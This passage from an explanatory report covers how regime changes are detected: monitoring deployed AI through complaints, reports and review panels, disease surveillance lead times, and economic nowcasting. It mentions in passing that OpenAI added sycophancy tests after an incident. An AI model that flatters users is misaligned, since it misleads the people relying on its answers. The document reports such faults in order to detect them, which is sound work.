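With λ₀ = 50 and λ₁ = 54 complaints a day, D is 0.156. If the operator accepts one false alarm a year, detection takes about 38 days. If the fault spreads to 16% of conversations, it adds 80 complaints a day and is obvious within a day. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in August 2025, with weeks of doubt before complaints rose sharply.

The calculation assumes that people complain independently, but a widely shared post about a decline may lead other users to look for mistakes and blame the same cause for errors they would previously have ignored. In the Claude Code case, complaints were mixed with speculation that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. Nolan quotes one user who still found the tool "barely usable" in the days after Anthropic fixed the last of the three problems. That user may have run into another fault or become more sensitive to ordinary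 mistakes, and we can't tell which from the complaint alone.

Many users don't report the errors they see. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), an interview study, several participants said it was hard to get everyone to record AI errors because recording them adds work and brings no reward. Some systems have a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but one participant objected that this isn't monitoring, because it "depends on the user clicking".

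Other users don't complain because they can't see the fault. An inexperienced programmer may accept insecure code that a specialist would reject, and a rejected loan applicant never learns what a better model would have decided. Complaints can also fall because the most dissatisfied users have given up and left, not just because the fault was repaired.

Even a complete count of complaints means little without a denominator, the number of times people used the system. If complaints rise from 100 to 150 a week while use doubles, the complaint rate has fallen by a quarter. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) notes that counts of incidents with medical AI often lack reliable denominators, and that the reports often don't show how much the AI contributed compared with other causes.

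### Turning reports into measurements

A structured form makes reports easier to count and compare. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) describes a hospital system in which clinicians can rate each answer from 1 to 10, choose reasons such as "omission" or "hallucination" (an invented statement), and add comments. The project team sorts incidents as they arrive and reviews them at monthly meetings. Its dashboard also shows how often clinicians use the system, so reports can be counted relative to use.

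*From model failure to system harm* proposes that each report should also record the product version, the setting, the input and output, what the user did next, how serious the result was and which group of patients it affected. An operator could then calculate complaints per thousand uses for each version and group. A jump in the rate for one version would suggest a change in the system, while a jump for one group of patients across all versions would suggest a change in the environment.

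The form has to be easy to fill in. Finlayson and colleagues add that the people responsible for a model should tell each clinician what happened to their report. Otherwise, clinicians may conclude that nobody reads the reports.

A standing panel reduces the problem of silent users because its members judge a fixed number of cases every week, whether or not they have noticed anything wrong. Suppose 30 nurses each judge five alerts a week, and the share they consider inappropriate rises from 60% to 80%. If one false alarm a year is acceptable, the delay formula gives a delay of about 98 judgments, which is less than a week's worth. Members should answer separately so that they don't influence one another. One team in the discussions held by Leest and colleagues asks affected customers whether its interventions were appropriate. Another wanted to collect customer feedback but had nowhere in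 its product to ask for it.

Blind review can show whether a reported decline is real. If the system may have changed, reviewers compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If the versions are equally good, the old version will win at least 32 of 50 comparisons only about 3% of the time. If the environment may have changed, the operator can mix recent cases with older ones, remove the dates and ask reviewers to grade the model's answers. This works less well when the content reveals the date, as a mention of COVID-19 would.

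A targeted test checks for the specific failure that people have reported. After the incidents described above, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and Anthropic added one for unexpected characters. These tests can catch the same fault if it recurs, but a test for a suspected regime change has to use fresh cases. In the sepsis example, doctors could have reviewed recent alerts to see how many of the patients had sepsis. If the true share had fallen from 12% to 6%, they would have needed to review about 450 alerts to detect the fall, with one false alarm per 10,000. A short-staffed hospital might reasonably pause the alerts first and review them later.

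### Asking experts before anything happens

Experts can also describe a disruptive event before it occurs, which is the idea behind the expert-driven monitoring that Leest and colleagues proposed in 2024. As described earlier, software compares the experts' scenarios with the observed inputs using Bayes' rule. For each scenario, an engineer records:

- which model the event would affect, and what the event is
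- how it would change the inputs, and how sure the expert is
- how likely, severe, sudden, lasting and recurrent it would be
- optionally, what to do if it happens

An expert's stated uncertainty affects how strongly the data support their scenario. Suppose a marketing expert expects a campaign to bring the average age of a shop's customers to 18, and the average turns out to be 20. The scenario would get half as much support if the expert had given a standard deviation of 1 year as it would if they had given 3 years. If the average had been exactly 18, the more confident forecast would have received three times as much support. In simulations, Leest and colleagues found that software could still identify a scenario from an inaccurate estimate if the expert had said they were unsure.

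Engineers can add scenarios by investigating what caused past drops in performance. When the inputs later drift, the software ranks the scenarios for the engineer on call, who often did not build the model and may know little about the business. It can also start a prepared response automatically if the evidence for one scenario is strong enough.

Leest and colleagues planned to test the proposal in workshops with practitioners, followed by surveys and interviews on whether it helped. In their 2025 discussions, they instead examined how teams already work, and none of the 37 participants had put this kind of scenario method into production.

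The discussions suggest two reasons why adoption is difficult. Teams had no systematic way to record outside events, and one practitioner called the external environment "a complex black-box system". They also disagreed about what counts as a correct model. Some data scientists were satisfied if predictions matched the true rates in the population, while business managers wanted a steady number of actions. An expert who reports that a model has gone wrong may therefore be describing a regime change, or only a result the business doesn't want.

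## How does disease surveillance detect outbreaks before confirmed cases rise?

Confirmed cases reach health agencies late because people have to fall ill, get tested and wait for a laboratory to report the result. Agencies can get earlier warning from web searches, helpline calls, virus levels in sewage and clinicians who report something unusual. For COVID-19, researchers have reported lead times ranging from none to about a month. In 281 US counties, virus levels in wastewater rose four to six days before outbreaks showed in case counts, but peaked barely before case counts did.

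### From infection to hospital

Each step between infection and hospital leaves a trace in a different data stream.

| Step | Data stream | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The body starts to shed virus | Virus in wastewater | The amount shed differs between variants |
| Symptoms begin | Web searches and social media posts | Healthy people also search, for example after a news report |
| People treat themselves | Pharmacy sales | Sales don't identify the disease |
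| People seek advice | Helpline calls, consultations, emergency visits | Many diseases share the same symptoms |
| People get tested | Share of tests that are positive | Depends on who gets tested |
| Laboratories report results | Confirmed cases | Results arrive late, and some never do |
| Some patients become severely ill | Hospital admissions, then deaths | Latest of all |

Early data streams tend to be less specific. Someone with a cough may search online about it whether the cause is flu, COVID-19 or smoke, while a positive test identifies the virus. People also skip steps, since some never have symptoms and others go straight to an emergency department.

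### Syndromic surveillance

Syndromic surveillance tracks symptoms, such as fever or diarrhea, without waiting for a diagnosis. Every day, England's system analyzes data on calls to a health helpline, visits to family doctors, consultations outside office hours, and emergency department visits. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) tested what this system can detect.

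They assumed that 92% of people who seek care do so on the first or second day of symptoms, so the data can be prompt. But most people with flu don't seek care, not every clinic sends data, and staff often record the visit under another heading. The share of flu patients who appear in the family-doctor data as having a flu-like illness is roughly

10% who consult × 64% whose practice sends data × 6% recorded as flu-like = 0.4%

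Of 100,000 people with flu, about 380 would therefore appear in the family-doctor data. The same calculation gives about 280 for the helpline, 190 for consultations outside office hours and 4 for emergency departments. These estimates are uncertain, since the share who consult a family doctor could be from 5% to 30%.

Colón-González and colleagues added simulated outbreaks to typical background counts and checked when the system raised an alarm on three days in a row. The system consistently detected flu pandemics, and detected them sooner if they were larger or if they began in July rather than later in the year.

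The system was unlikely to detect an outbreak of cryptosporidiosis, a diarrheal disease spread through contaminated water, if fewer than 1,000 people had symptoms. In the large city the researchers modeled, 1,000 patients with symptoms would add only about 28 records across all four streams. Those records would not arrive together, because days or weeks can pass between infection and symptoms.

### How an algorithm decides that a count is unusual

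To recognize an unusual count, software needs to know what is normal for the time of year. The UK Health Security Agency does this for weekly disease counts with a method called the Flexible Farrington Algorithm, which *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* sets out. The algorithm fits a model to the previous five years:

ln μ = θ + βt + δ

Here μ is the expected count in week t, θ sets the overall level, β is the long-term trend, and δ is the effect of the season. The algorithm divides the year into ten periods, sets δ to zero for the weeks around the current date, and gives each of the other periods its own δ. Because the model works with logarithms, a δ of 0.69 means that the disease is about twice as common in that period as at the current time of year. A β of 0.002 means growth of about 11% a year.

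Even without an outbreak, counts vary around μ. Infectious diseases come in clusters, so their counts vary more than counts of independent events would. The algorithm allows for this by setting the variance to φμ and estimating φ from the data. It then calculates a threshold U that the count would exceed only about 0.5% of the time without an outbreak, and gives the week a score:

X = (observed count − expected count) / (U − expected count)

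An alarm sounds when X is at least 1. For example, if the expected count is 40 and φ is 2, the threshold U is 66. X would then be 0.5 in a week with 53 cases and 1.5 in a week with 79, so only the second week would raise an alarm. If the cases were independent, φ would be 1 and the threshold would be only 57.

Past outbreaks could make the algorithm less sensitive by raising the expected count. To prevent this, it gives less weight to past weeks with counts far above what the model predicts. If the standardized difference between a week's count and the prediction is more than 2.58, the algorithm divides that week's weight by the square of the difference. A week with a standardized difference of 5 gets a twenty-fifth of the normal weight.

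An agency that monitored 1,000 diseases this way would get about five false alarms a week. The software therefore ranks the flagged diseases by score for investigation, according to *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*. England's syndromic system uses a related model that also allows for weekdays and public holidays. Its staff compare each unusual count with other evidence, such as laboratory tests, before they act. Colón-González and colleagues report that only about 0.8% of these counts lead to public health action. Some of the rest are real increases that need no response.

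### Alert clinicians and the first AIDS cases

An algorithm can only monitor categories that somebody has defined, and a new disease has no diagnostic code, no test and no five-year history of case counts. Event-based surveillance fills this gap by collecting reports of unusual events, such as a doctor's call about a strange cluster of patients or a local news story about sudden deaths.

AIDS came to light partly through requests for pentamidine, a drug for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had been the country's only supplier since 1967. This lung infection was almost unknown in adults unless cancer, another illness or medical treatment had severely weakened their immune systems. *Epidemiologic Aspects of the Current Outbreak of Kaposi's Sarcoma and Opportunistic Infections* (1982) reports a CDC task force's later review of the requests. The task force found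 one questionable request for an adult with no such underlying condition in the period from January 1976 to June 1980, nine in the second half of 1980, and 42 more by November 1981.

Sandy Ford, the CDC technician who handled the requests, noticed the increase in early 1981. *In Memoriam* (Schultz and Bloch, 2016) recounts that one New York doctor asked for a second course of the drug because the first had not worked, which had never happened before. Two weeks later, another doctor told Ford about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer. All of these patients were gay men. Ford alerted a supervisor.

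Meanwhile, doctors in Los Angeles were working with a CDC officer on a report. CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), dated June 5, described five young men with the infection and was the first published report on AIDS. In a note added in 1996, James Curran, who had led the task force, credits the doctors' alertness and CDC staff's diligence. He writes that the drug requests had worried CDC scientists before the news from Los Angeles reached them.

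A simple count could have raised the alarm even earlier. At the old rate of one request in 54 months, the chance of two or more in six months was about 0.6%, yet nine arrived in the second half of 1980. But someone would have had to decide in advance to keep a separate count of adults without an underlying condition. Ford also learned things from the doctors that a count would not have shown, such as the link with a rare cancer.

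The warning came before the CDC had defined the disease, so there were no confirmed cases to count. It still lagged behind the spread of infection, because HIV can take years to cause severe illness. Curran and Jaffe (2011), in *AIDS*, describe a study of about 7,000 gay men in San Francisco, 30% of whom were already infected when the first few of them developed AIDS in 1981. Extrapolating to the whole country would give as many as 200,000 to 300,000 infected gay men.

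### What wastewater can detect

Wastewater contains virus from people who never get tested. *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System* (Link, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) measured how well wastewater data reveals COVID-19 outbreaks and peaks, using data from 281 US counties between 2021 and 2024. The paper compared two ways of detecting an outbreak from the same kind of data. One detects exponential growth in the virus level. The other, a standard method, estimates the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects.

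| What the method detects | Sensitivity (share of real events detected) | Positive predictive value (share of alarms that were right) |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks, from exponential growth | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Outbreaks, from the reproduction number (best version) | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Peaks, using a set of rules | 0.84 | 0.70 |

If each outbreak sets off at most one correct alarm, the growth method would detect 82 of 100 outbreaks and raise about 46 false alarms, while the reproduction-number method would detect 58 and raise about 247. The choice of detector therefore matters a great deal even with the same data source. Some of the "false" alarms may have corresponded to real outbreaks, because Link and colleagues defined outbreaks by reported cases, which miss many infections.

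Wastewater signals led case counts by four to six days at the start of outbreaks but had almost no lead at the peaks. Link and colleagues consider this consistent with wastewater tracking prevalence (the number of people infected at a given time) more than incidence (the number newly infected each day). An infected person enters the case count once but sheds virus for many days.

An invented example shows why this shortens the lead at a peak. New infections rise by ten a day to 100 on day 10, then fall by ten a day. Each person sheds virus for nine days, starting on the day of infection, and gets a positive test result four days after infection. Virus appears in the wastewater on day 1 and the first positive result on day 5, so wastewater leads by four days. The number of people shedding virus grows for as long as more people start shedding than stop, which is until day 14. Positive results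 also peak on day 14, so wastewater has no lead at the peak.

### Why reported leads range from none to weeks

Studies elsewhere have found very different lead times. *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) compared 345 wastewater samples from Montpellier, France, with 15 health measures between July 2020 and November 2025. *Comparative Performance of Wastewater, Clinical, and Digital Surveillance Indicators for COVID-19 Monitoring* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studied a city in southern China for 15 months after the country relaxed its COVID-19 policy. *Development of an early alert model for pandemic situations in Germany* (Wang, Lentzen and colleagues, 2023) used Google searches and Twitter posts about symptoms.

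| Indicator | Compared with | Reported lead |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater, US counties (Link and colleagues) | Start of outbreaks | 4 to 6 days |
| | Peaks | Almost none |
| Wastewater, Montpellier (Liabeuf and colleagues) | Measures based on positive tests | 10 days on average |
| | Hospital measures other than deaths | 19 days on average |
| Wastewater, Chinese city (Zhang and colleagues) | Reported cases | None (strongest association on the same day) |
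| Searches and posts, Germany (Wang and colleagues) | Start of a rise in confirmed cases | 15 days (median) |
| | Start of a rise in hospital admissions | 6 days (median) |

Much of the variation in wastewater's lead over case counts can come from whether researchers date the data by when samples were taken or when results arrived. Suppose people start to shed virus two days after infection and take a test on day 5. By sampling date, wastewater leads by three days. If the laboratory needs four days to process the wastewater, its result arrives on day 6. Wastewater then has no lead if the health agency also gets the test results on day 6, and a week's lead if they arrive on day 13. In China, hospitals send case reports electronically within 24 hours, which may help explain why wastewater had no clear lead there.

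Confirmed cases also depend on how many people are tested. If a region can process only 1,000 tests a day, its confirmed cases can't rise above 1,000 a day however fast the virus spreads, but the virus level in wastewater can keep rising. When people stop getting tested, confirmed cases can fall during an outbreak. In Montpellier, the number of positive tests relative to the virus level in wastewater changed when France ended its health pass and testing became concentrated among people with symptoms.

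Lead times also differ between phases of an epidemic, such as outbreaks and peaks. In Montpellier, they varied greatly from wave to wave. During the first Omicron wave, the wastewater signal rose before some measures based on positive tests but after emergency data on symptoms. One possible reason is that people shed less virus. Liabeuf and colleagues cite a model that put the reduction at about 20% for the Delta variant and 50% to 60% for Omicron.

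The method of analysis can make the lead look longer. Liabeuf and colleagues tested leads of up to 30 days and chose the one that gave the strongest correlation. The longest lead they report, for deaths, is also 30 days, so the limit of the search may have determined it. They had only one or two samples a week and drew a smooth curve between them to estimate daily values. The curve between two samples depends on the later one, which nobody would have had at the time. They acknowledge that their results show a lead in hindsight and are not true forecasts.

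### Ten checks on a claimed lead

Mellor and colleagues' recommendations for studies of leading indicators address many of these problems. They start with the causal mechanism. A good explanation of the mechanism can show that one series plausibly leads another even when the two involve different people. For example, one study proposed that sales of non-prescription medicines lead deaths from respiratory disease because the sales reflect infections in the community, which later reach the people who die.

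The German leads are hard to explain in this way. People usually test positive before they enter hospital, so searches should lead admissions by more than they lead confirmed cases. But Wang and colleagues found that searches led admissions by 6 days and confirmed cases by 15. These figures may reflect how the researchers defined and matched the rises more than the course of the disease. They counted an alert as correct if a rise began within the next 30 days. Even so, alerts from searches and posts combined preceded only half of the rises in cases, and 29% of the alerts were false.

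**Population overlap** matters because one signal's lead over another can come from differences between the groups they measure. Young people are more likely to search online, and older people are more likely to need a hospital bed. If a virus spreads among students before it reaches older people, searches will rise weeks before admissions. If the next outbreak starts in care homes, that lead may disappear. Geography can cause the same problem. Montpellier's treatment plant serves about 37% of the people in its department, while most of the study's health measures cover the whole department.

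Revisions affect the latest days most. If an agency dates tests by when people took them, those days usually seem to show a decline because some results haven't arrived. An analyst can estimate the missing results, which adds uncertainty, or leave out the latest days, which shortens the early warning. Counting results by the date they arrive avoids the gap but distorts the trend. Because figures are revised later, a fair study uses the ones that were available on each date. One US collection of COVID-19 data makes this possible by storing an issue date with every figure.

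A single average can hide changes in the relationship between an indicator and the disease. New variants, vaccines and testing rules can alter this relationship, so Mellor and colleagues advise analyzing several periods separately. Zhang and colleagues did this with 60-day windows. Over the whole study, the virus concentration in wastewater had a correlation of 0.70 with reported cases, but in the middle half of the windows, the correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.77. Searches for symptoms were less reliable, and those for "cough" had a slightly negative correlation with cases over the whole study.

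Some indicators improve on a **baseline**, such as a forecast from past case counts alone. In one study that Mellor and colleagues describe, medical insurance claims, online symptom surveys and Google searches each improved on that kind of forecast for COVID-19 cases.

Wang and colleagues report no such comparison for their most striking result. They trained a neural network on searches and posts to predict whether confirmed cases would rise 14 days later. It achieved an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, but the test covered only 36 overlapping periods, ending on consecutive days in spring 2022. The published scores imply that cases were rising in about 24 of them. A program that always predicted a rise would have scored 0.80, so the test is weak evidence of how the network would perform in another wave.

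The other five recommendations are more technical:

- **Events and states.** Researchers should say whether a person enters each series once, as with a new infection, or on many days, as with virus shedding.
- **Time and place.** They should avoid creating data that nobody measured. If one series is weekly, they should convert the daily series to weekly values and not the other way around.
- **Smoothing.** An average centered on today uses tomorrow's data. An average of past days avoids this but reacts late, especially if it covers 21 days instead of 7.
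- **Transformations.** Counts and growth rates can give different leads, so researchers should choose between them on principle and not pick the one with the longest lead.
- **Uncertainty.** A lead should come with a range, because a single number hides how much it depends on noise and on the choice of model.

### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate how many US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. It was meant to predict the CDC's figures, which came out about two weeks late. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a critique published in *Science* in 2014, traces the failure to two main problems.

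Google's engineers built the first version of Google Flu Trends by comparing 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points on flu, so some terms were bound to match by chance. Searches about high school basketball matched well because the basketball season overlaps with flu season. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but the model was still, in the critique's words, "part flu detector, part winter detector". It completely missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

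Google updated the model in 2009, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. News coverage may have prompted healthy people to search during the 2012–13 season, but that can't explain errors lasting more than two years. According to the critique, changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011, Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches, which could lead someone looking up flu to search for treatments. In February 2012, it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which could lead people to search for the difference between a cold and flu.

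Both kinds of search closely tracked the model's errors. This evidence is indirect, because Google never published the 45 search terms the model used.

If this explanation is right, the mechanism P(search | flu) changed. Suppose 5% of people with flu search for a treatment, and the new suggestions raise that to 10%. Searches double even though no more people have flu, so a model that learned the old relation estimates twice as much flu. The early-warning system's own environment had changed, and its users could detect this only by comparing its estimates with the slower CDC figures.

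That comparison would also have shown that Google Flu Trends was a poor substitute for those figures. A simple forecast based on the CDC's own delayed data and the time of year had an average error 36% smaller than that of Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu levels.

The searches still contained useful information. A model that combined Google's estimates with the delayed CDC data, and corrected for Google's recent errors, reduced the average error by a further quarter. The correction worked because an estimate that was too high one week was likely to be too high the next. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who also wrote the critique, stress in *Twitter* (2014), a later reply to other researchers, that such problems are not inherent to research with large datasets. Correcting an indicator this way still requires official figures to keep arriving,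 so search data can supplement traditional surveillance but can't safely replace it.

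## How do central banks estimate the economy before official figures arrive?

Central banks face the same delay as health agencies. The official measure of economic growth arrives weeks or months late, so they estimate it from faster statistics such as job numbers, factory surveys and shop sales, which is called nowcasting. Nowcasts tracked the US economic collapse of 2020 almost week by week, but the pandemic disrupted the statistical relationships they relied on, and one leading nowcast was not published for two years.

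### Late, revised and uneven data

A nowcast estimates gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, before the official figure arrives, much as a fraud model predicts a label before it is known. The first official US estimate comes about 30 days after a quarter ends, so a slump that starts in the first week of a quarter doesn't appear in the GDP figures for about four months.

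Revisions can be large. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed US GDP shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8%, which is how much it would fall if that pace continued for a year. The third estimate put the rate at 6.3%.

Other statistics arrive after different delays. *Tracking the economy at high frequency* (García-Albán and Jarrín, 2025) lists average delays for Ecuador of 11 days for bank credit, 15 for vehicle sales, 45 for total sales and 105 for GDP. Customs records show trade day by day, but officials publish them only monthly, so the daily detail gives no earlier warning. On any given date, some series run up to the previous week and others stop months earlier, a pattern economists call a ragged edge.

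### A few hidden factors

Many economic series rise and fall together because they have common causes. A dynamic factor model uses this pattern to summarize dozens of series with a few hidden variables, called factors. In its simplest form, it has two equations:

xₜ = Λfₜ + eₜ

fₜ = Φfₜ₋₁ + uₜ

xₜ is the list of all series in month t, and fₜ is the much shorter list of factors. The table Λ contains the loadings, which set how strongly each series responds to each factor. eₜ is the part of each series that the factors don't explain, such as the effect of a strike on steel output. In the second equation, Φ sets how much last month's factors carry over into this month, and uₜ is the part of this month's factors that last month's don't predict.

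Nobody observes the factors, so software estimates them with a procedure called the Kalman filter. The filter first uses the second equation to predict this month's factors. It then compares each published figure with the value those factors imply and adjusts the factors by part of the difference. The adjustment is larger if the factors are uncertain and smaller if the series is noisy.

Suppose there is one factor, which the filter predicts will be 0 with a variance of 1. Retail sales equal the factor plus noise with a variance of 1. If retail sales come in at −2, the estimate moves 1/(1 + 1), or half, of the way from 0 to −2. The new estimate is −1, and its variance falls to 0.5. If the noise had a variance of 3, the estimate would move only a quarter of the way, to −0.5. If retail sales haven't been published yet, the filter skips them, and the estimate stays at 0 with a variance of 1 unless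 other series change it.

The same procedure handles GDP, which the model treats as a monthly series with two of every three values missing. Ginker and Suhoy, in *Nowcasting and monitoring Israeli real economic activity*, a study from the Bank of Israel, use a standard approximation to link quarterly growth to growth in the latest five months:

quarterly growth = ⅓y₅ + ⅔y₄ + y₃ + ⅔y₂ + ⅓y₁

Here y₅ is growth in the quarter's last month and y₁ is growth four months earlier. A sudden fall in March therefore contributes a third of its size to first-quarter growth and two-thirds to second-quarter growth. This is partly why the collapse of March 2020 looked modest in first-quarter GDP.

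### Tracing a revision to its cause

When new figures arrive, the model's prediction for each one is already on record. The difference between the two is called news, and each item of news changes the nowcast in proportion to a weight:

change in nowcast = sum over releases of weight × (published figure − predicted figure)

If a factory survey comes in 1.5 points below the model's prediction and has a weight of 0.2, it changes the growth estimate by 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.3 percentage points, for example from 2.0% to 1.7%. If retail sales on the same day are 0.5 points better than predicted and have a weight of 0.1, they raise the estimate by 0.05 points, to 1.75%. Even a very bad figure doesn't change the estimate if the model predicted it exactly.

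Because the total adds up the effects of individual releases, economists can see which release caused a revision. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives an example from July 7, 2023, when the bank's nowcast had fallen by 0.6 percentage points in a week because of disappointing figures from factory surveys and international trade. An economist who knew that, say, a port strike had distorted the trade figures could discount that part of the revision.

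The decomposition explains why the estimate moved, but it can't show whether the weights are still right. The estimate can also move when agencies correct old figures or when economists periodically re-estimate the model.

### A weekly index in March 2020

Monthly statistics were too slow to track the economy during the pandemic. *Measuring Real Activity Using a Weekly Economic Index* (Lewis, Mertens and colleagues, 2020) combines ten weekly series into one index, mostly from private sources such as industry groups. The table shows when each series enters the index, with its weight in brackets.

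| Days after the week ends | Series added |
|---|---|
| 3 | Retail sales (0.28), consumer confidence (0.23), steel production (0.36) |
| 5 | New claims for unemployment benefits (−0.37), income and payroll taxes withheld from wages (0.30), fuel sales (0.22), rail traffic (0.34), electricity output (0.12) |
| 10 | Temporary and contract employment (0.40) |
| 12 | Continuing claims for unemployment benefits (−0.41) |

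Most of the series enter as changes from the same week a year earlier, which removes most seasonal patterns. Lewis and colleagues put all ten series on a common scale and chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures as much of their joint variation as possible. They then rescaled the result to match annual GDP growth, so a reading of 2% that lasted a full quarter would correspond to GDP about 2% higher than a year earlier.

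They left out restaurant bookings and air travel, partly because these data focus on the industries the pandemic hit hardest and would have made the index overstate the downturn. They also left out card spending because the firms that supply the data had changed whom they covered.

*U.S. Economic Activity During the Early Weeks of the SARS-Cov-2 Outbreak* (Lewis, Mertens and Stock, 2020) used data up to April 2. The index was 1.58% at the end of February, −3.22% for the week ending March 21 and −6.19% for the following week. The first official GDP figure for the first quarter was still about four weeks away, and the figure for the second quarter came out on July 30. The index reached its lowest point, −11.45%, in the last full week of April.

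The president had declared a national emergency on March 13, and California had told people to stay at home on March 19. People already knew about the collapse by then, so the index was useful mainly for measuring its size.

Retail sales, one of the components, moved the wrong way at first, surging in the week ending March 21 because people were stocking up. During the crisis, the first estimate each week was also unrealistically high because it came out before the figures on unemployment claims, which were driving most of the fall. Lewis and colleagues began to fill the gap with forecasts of those claims.

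Sixteen days after the second quarter ended, the index implied that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 33.1%. Two weeks later, the first official estimate put the decline at 32.9%. This accuracy was partly luck. For 2019, the same calculation would have shown GDP shrinking at rates between 0.7% and 1.6% in all four quarters, although it grew in every one.

The false signals arose because the index measures growth over a whole year. A year's growth is roughly the average of four annualized quarterly rates, so an error of half a percentage point for the year becomes an error of about two points when economists derive the latest quarter's rate from it. A second way of converting the index to quarterly growth gave positive rates throughout 2019 and was almost as accurate for the collapse.

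### What surveys added in Israel

Ginker and Suhoy tested whether business surveys would have improved nowcasts during the same crisis. Israel's statistics office requires managers to report each month, on a five-point scale, whether output, sales and employment are rising or falling. Their answers arrive well before the official figures on production and revenue.

The researchers reconstructed the data as they stood each week from January 2020 to January 2021. They used the surveys either to fill in the missing latest months of the slow official series or as extra series in the model, and tried both approaches with two treatments of any remaining gaps. The table shows the average size of the error in GDP growth over the four quarters of 2020, in percentage points.

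| Treatment of remaining gaps | No surveys | Surveys fill in missing official figures | Surveys as extra series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the missing values from other series | 2.37 | 1.81 | 3.22 |
| Give missing values no weight | 2.75 | 1.79 | 3.17 |

The surveys improved the nowcast when they stood in for a specific official figure, but worsened it when they were added to the model without an assigned role. Ginker and Suhoy suggest that duplicates of existing series add noise. The evidence is thin, because it covers only four quarters and most of the improvement came in the second.

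The choice of data mattered even more in Israel, where the existing monthly index of the economy showed almost no sign of the crisis in 2020. By contrast, an index that Ginker and Suhoy built from 40 series fell sharply in March and further in April.

### When the nowcast itself breaks

A nowcast relies on loadings and weights learned from past data, so a regime change can make it wrong just when people need it most. In Ecuador, bank credit fell along with sales in the 2015–16 recession. In 2020, national sales fell by nearly 40% at the worst point, but credit kept growing, partly because banks let customers postpone repayments. In a model fitted to the earlier relationship, that credit growth would have raised the estimate of economic activity.

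The New York Fed published its Staff Nowcast, which uses a dynamic factor model, every week from April 2016 until September 2021. It then suspended publication, citing "uncertainty around the pandemic and the consequent volatility in the data" (quoted in MNI's *NY Fed Nowcast Report Suspension*). It resumed on September 8, 2023, with a rebuilt model. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the new model.

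| Part of the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Data for estimation | Latest 15 years | Everything since 1985 |
| Long-run growth | Fixed average | Can drift slowly |
| Typical size of shocks | Fixed | Can change over time |
| Extreme readings | No special treatment | Can count as one-time outliers, two to five times the usual size |
| Factors | Global, surveys, labor, real activity | Global, surveys, labor, prices, COVID-19 |
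| Influence between factors | Each depends on its own past | Each can also depend on the others' past |
| Published result | One estimate | An estimate with 50% and 68% probability bands |

The bank also dropped two of the input series, one because it largely duplicated another and one because of inconsistent data.

Letting the size of shocks vary changes how far the Kalman filter moves in response to new data. In the retail example, it moved by half of the difference. If retail sales alone become erratic and the variance of their noise rises to 9, the filter moves by only a tenth. If many related series start to swing together, the model attributes the swings to the factor, so the factor's variance rises instead. With a factor variance of 9 and a noise variance of 1, the filter moves by nine-tenths. The rebuilt model can therefore give little weight to one erratic series and still respond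 quickly to a real slump.

Almuzara and colleagues tested the rebuilt model by reconstructing the nowcasts it would have produced each week since 2006, using the data available at the time. Before the pandemic, it was about as accurate as the old model, with a typical error of 1.1 percentage points on the day before the first GDP release, compared with 1.2 for the old model. From late 2020 to early 2023, the rebuilt model's typical error was 2.8 points, and the nowcast made a day before the release was hardly better than the one made two months before. The paper gives no figures for the old model in that period, so it doesn't show how much the rebuilding helped.

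The reconstruction for the second quarter of 2020 was dramatic.

| Date in 2020 | Estimated annual growth rate | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Before April | 1.4% | |
| April 3 | −2.2% | New model estimates, including the COVID-19 factor |
| Two weeks later | −16.4% | Two factory surveys |
| Early May | −143.1% | April job figures |
| A week later | −105.4% | A better factory survey and revised treatment of outliers |
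| End of the quarter's updates | −36.6% | Better job figures in May, then further outlier revisions |
| First official figure, July 30 | −32.9% | |

No economy can shrink by 143%, so the model was still overreacting in May. Its probability bands were also too narrow. At the end, the 68% band was 2.8 points wide, but the official figure was 3.7 points from the estimate. The test also used hindsight, because the COVID-19 factor operates only from March to September 2020, and nobody could have known those dates in April 2020.

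The model failed in a less obvious way during the 2008 recession. In the reconstruction, its growth estimate for the last quarter of that year rose from about 1.4% in early September to 2.7% on October 10, because it treated lower-than-expected import prices as a positive signal, although prices can also fall when demand is collapsing. The last nowcast before the official release was −2.6%, well above the eventual figure of −6.3%.

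The rebuilt model's revisions are also harder to trace in turbulent times. Changes to its parameters and its treatment of outliers, which don't correspond to any new figure an economist could look up, accounted for 6% of the nowcast's movement in 2017–2019 and 19% in 2021–2022.

### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Economists also have a formal test of whether a forecasting model has stopped working as well as it used to. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, compare a model's errors on new data with its errors on the data used to fit it. For each new forecast they compute

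surprise loss = loss on the new forecast − average loss on the fitting data

The loss is usually the squared error. If the model is as reliable as before, the surprise losses should average about zero. The test statistic for n forecasts is

t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ

where σ measures how much the losses vary, with allowance for errors that cluster in time. A value above 1.645 signals a breakdown, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose the average squared error was 1.0 on the fitting data and 1.5 over 40 new forecasts, and σ is 1.5. Then t is 2.1, which signals a breakdown. After only ten such forecasts, t would be 1.05, which doesn't.

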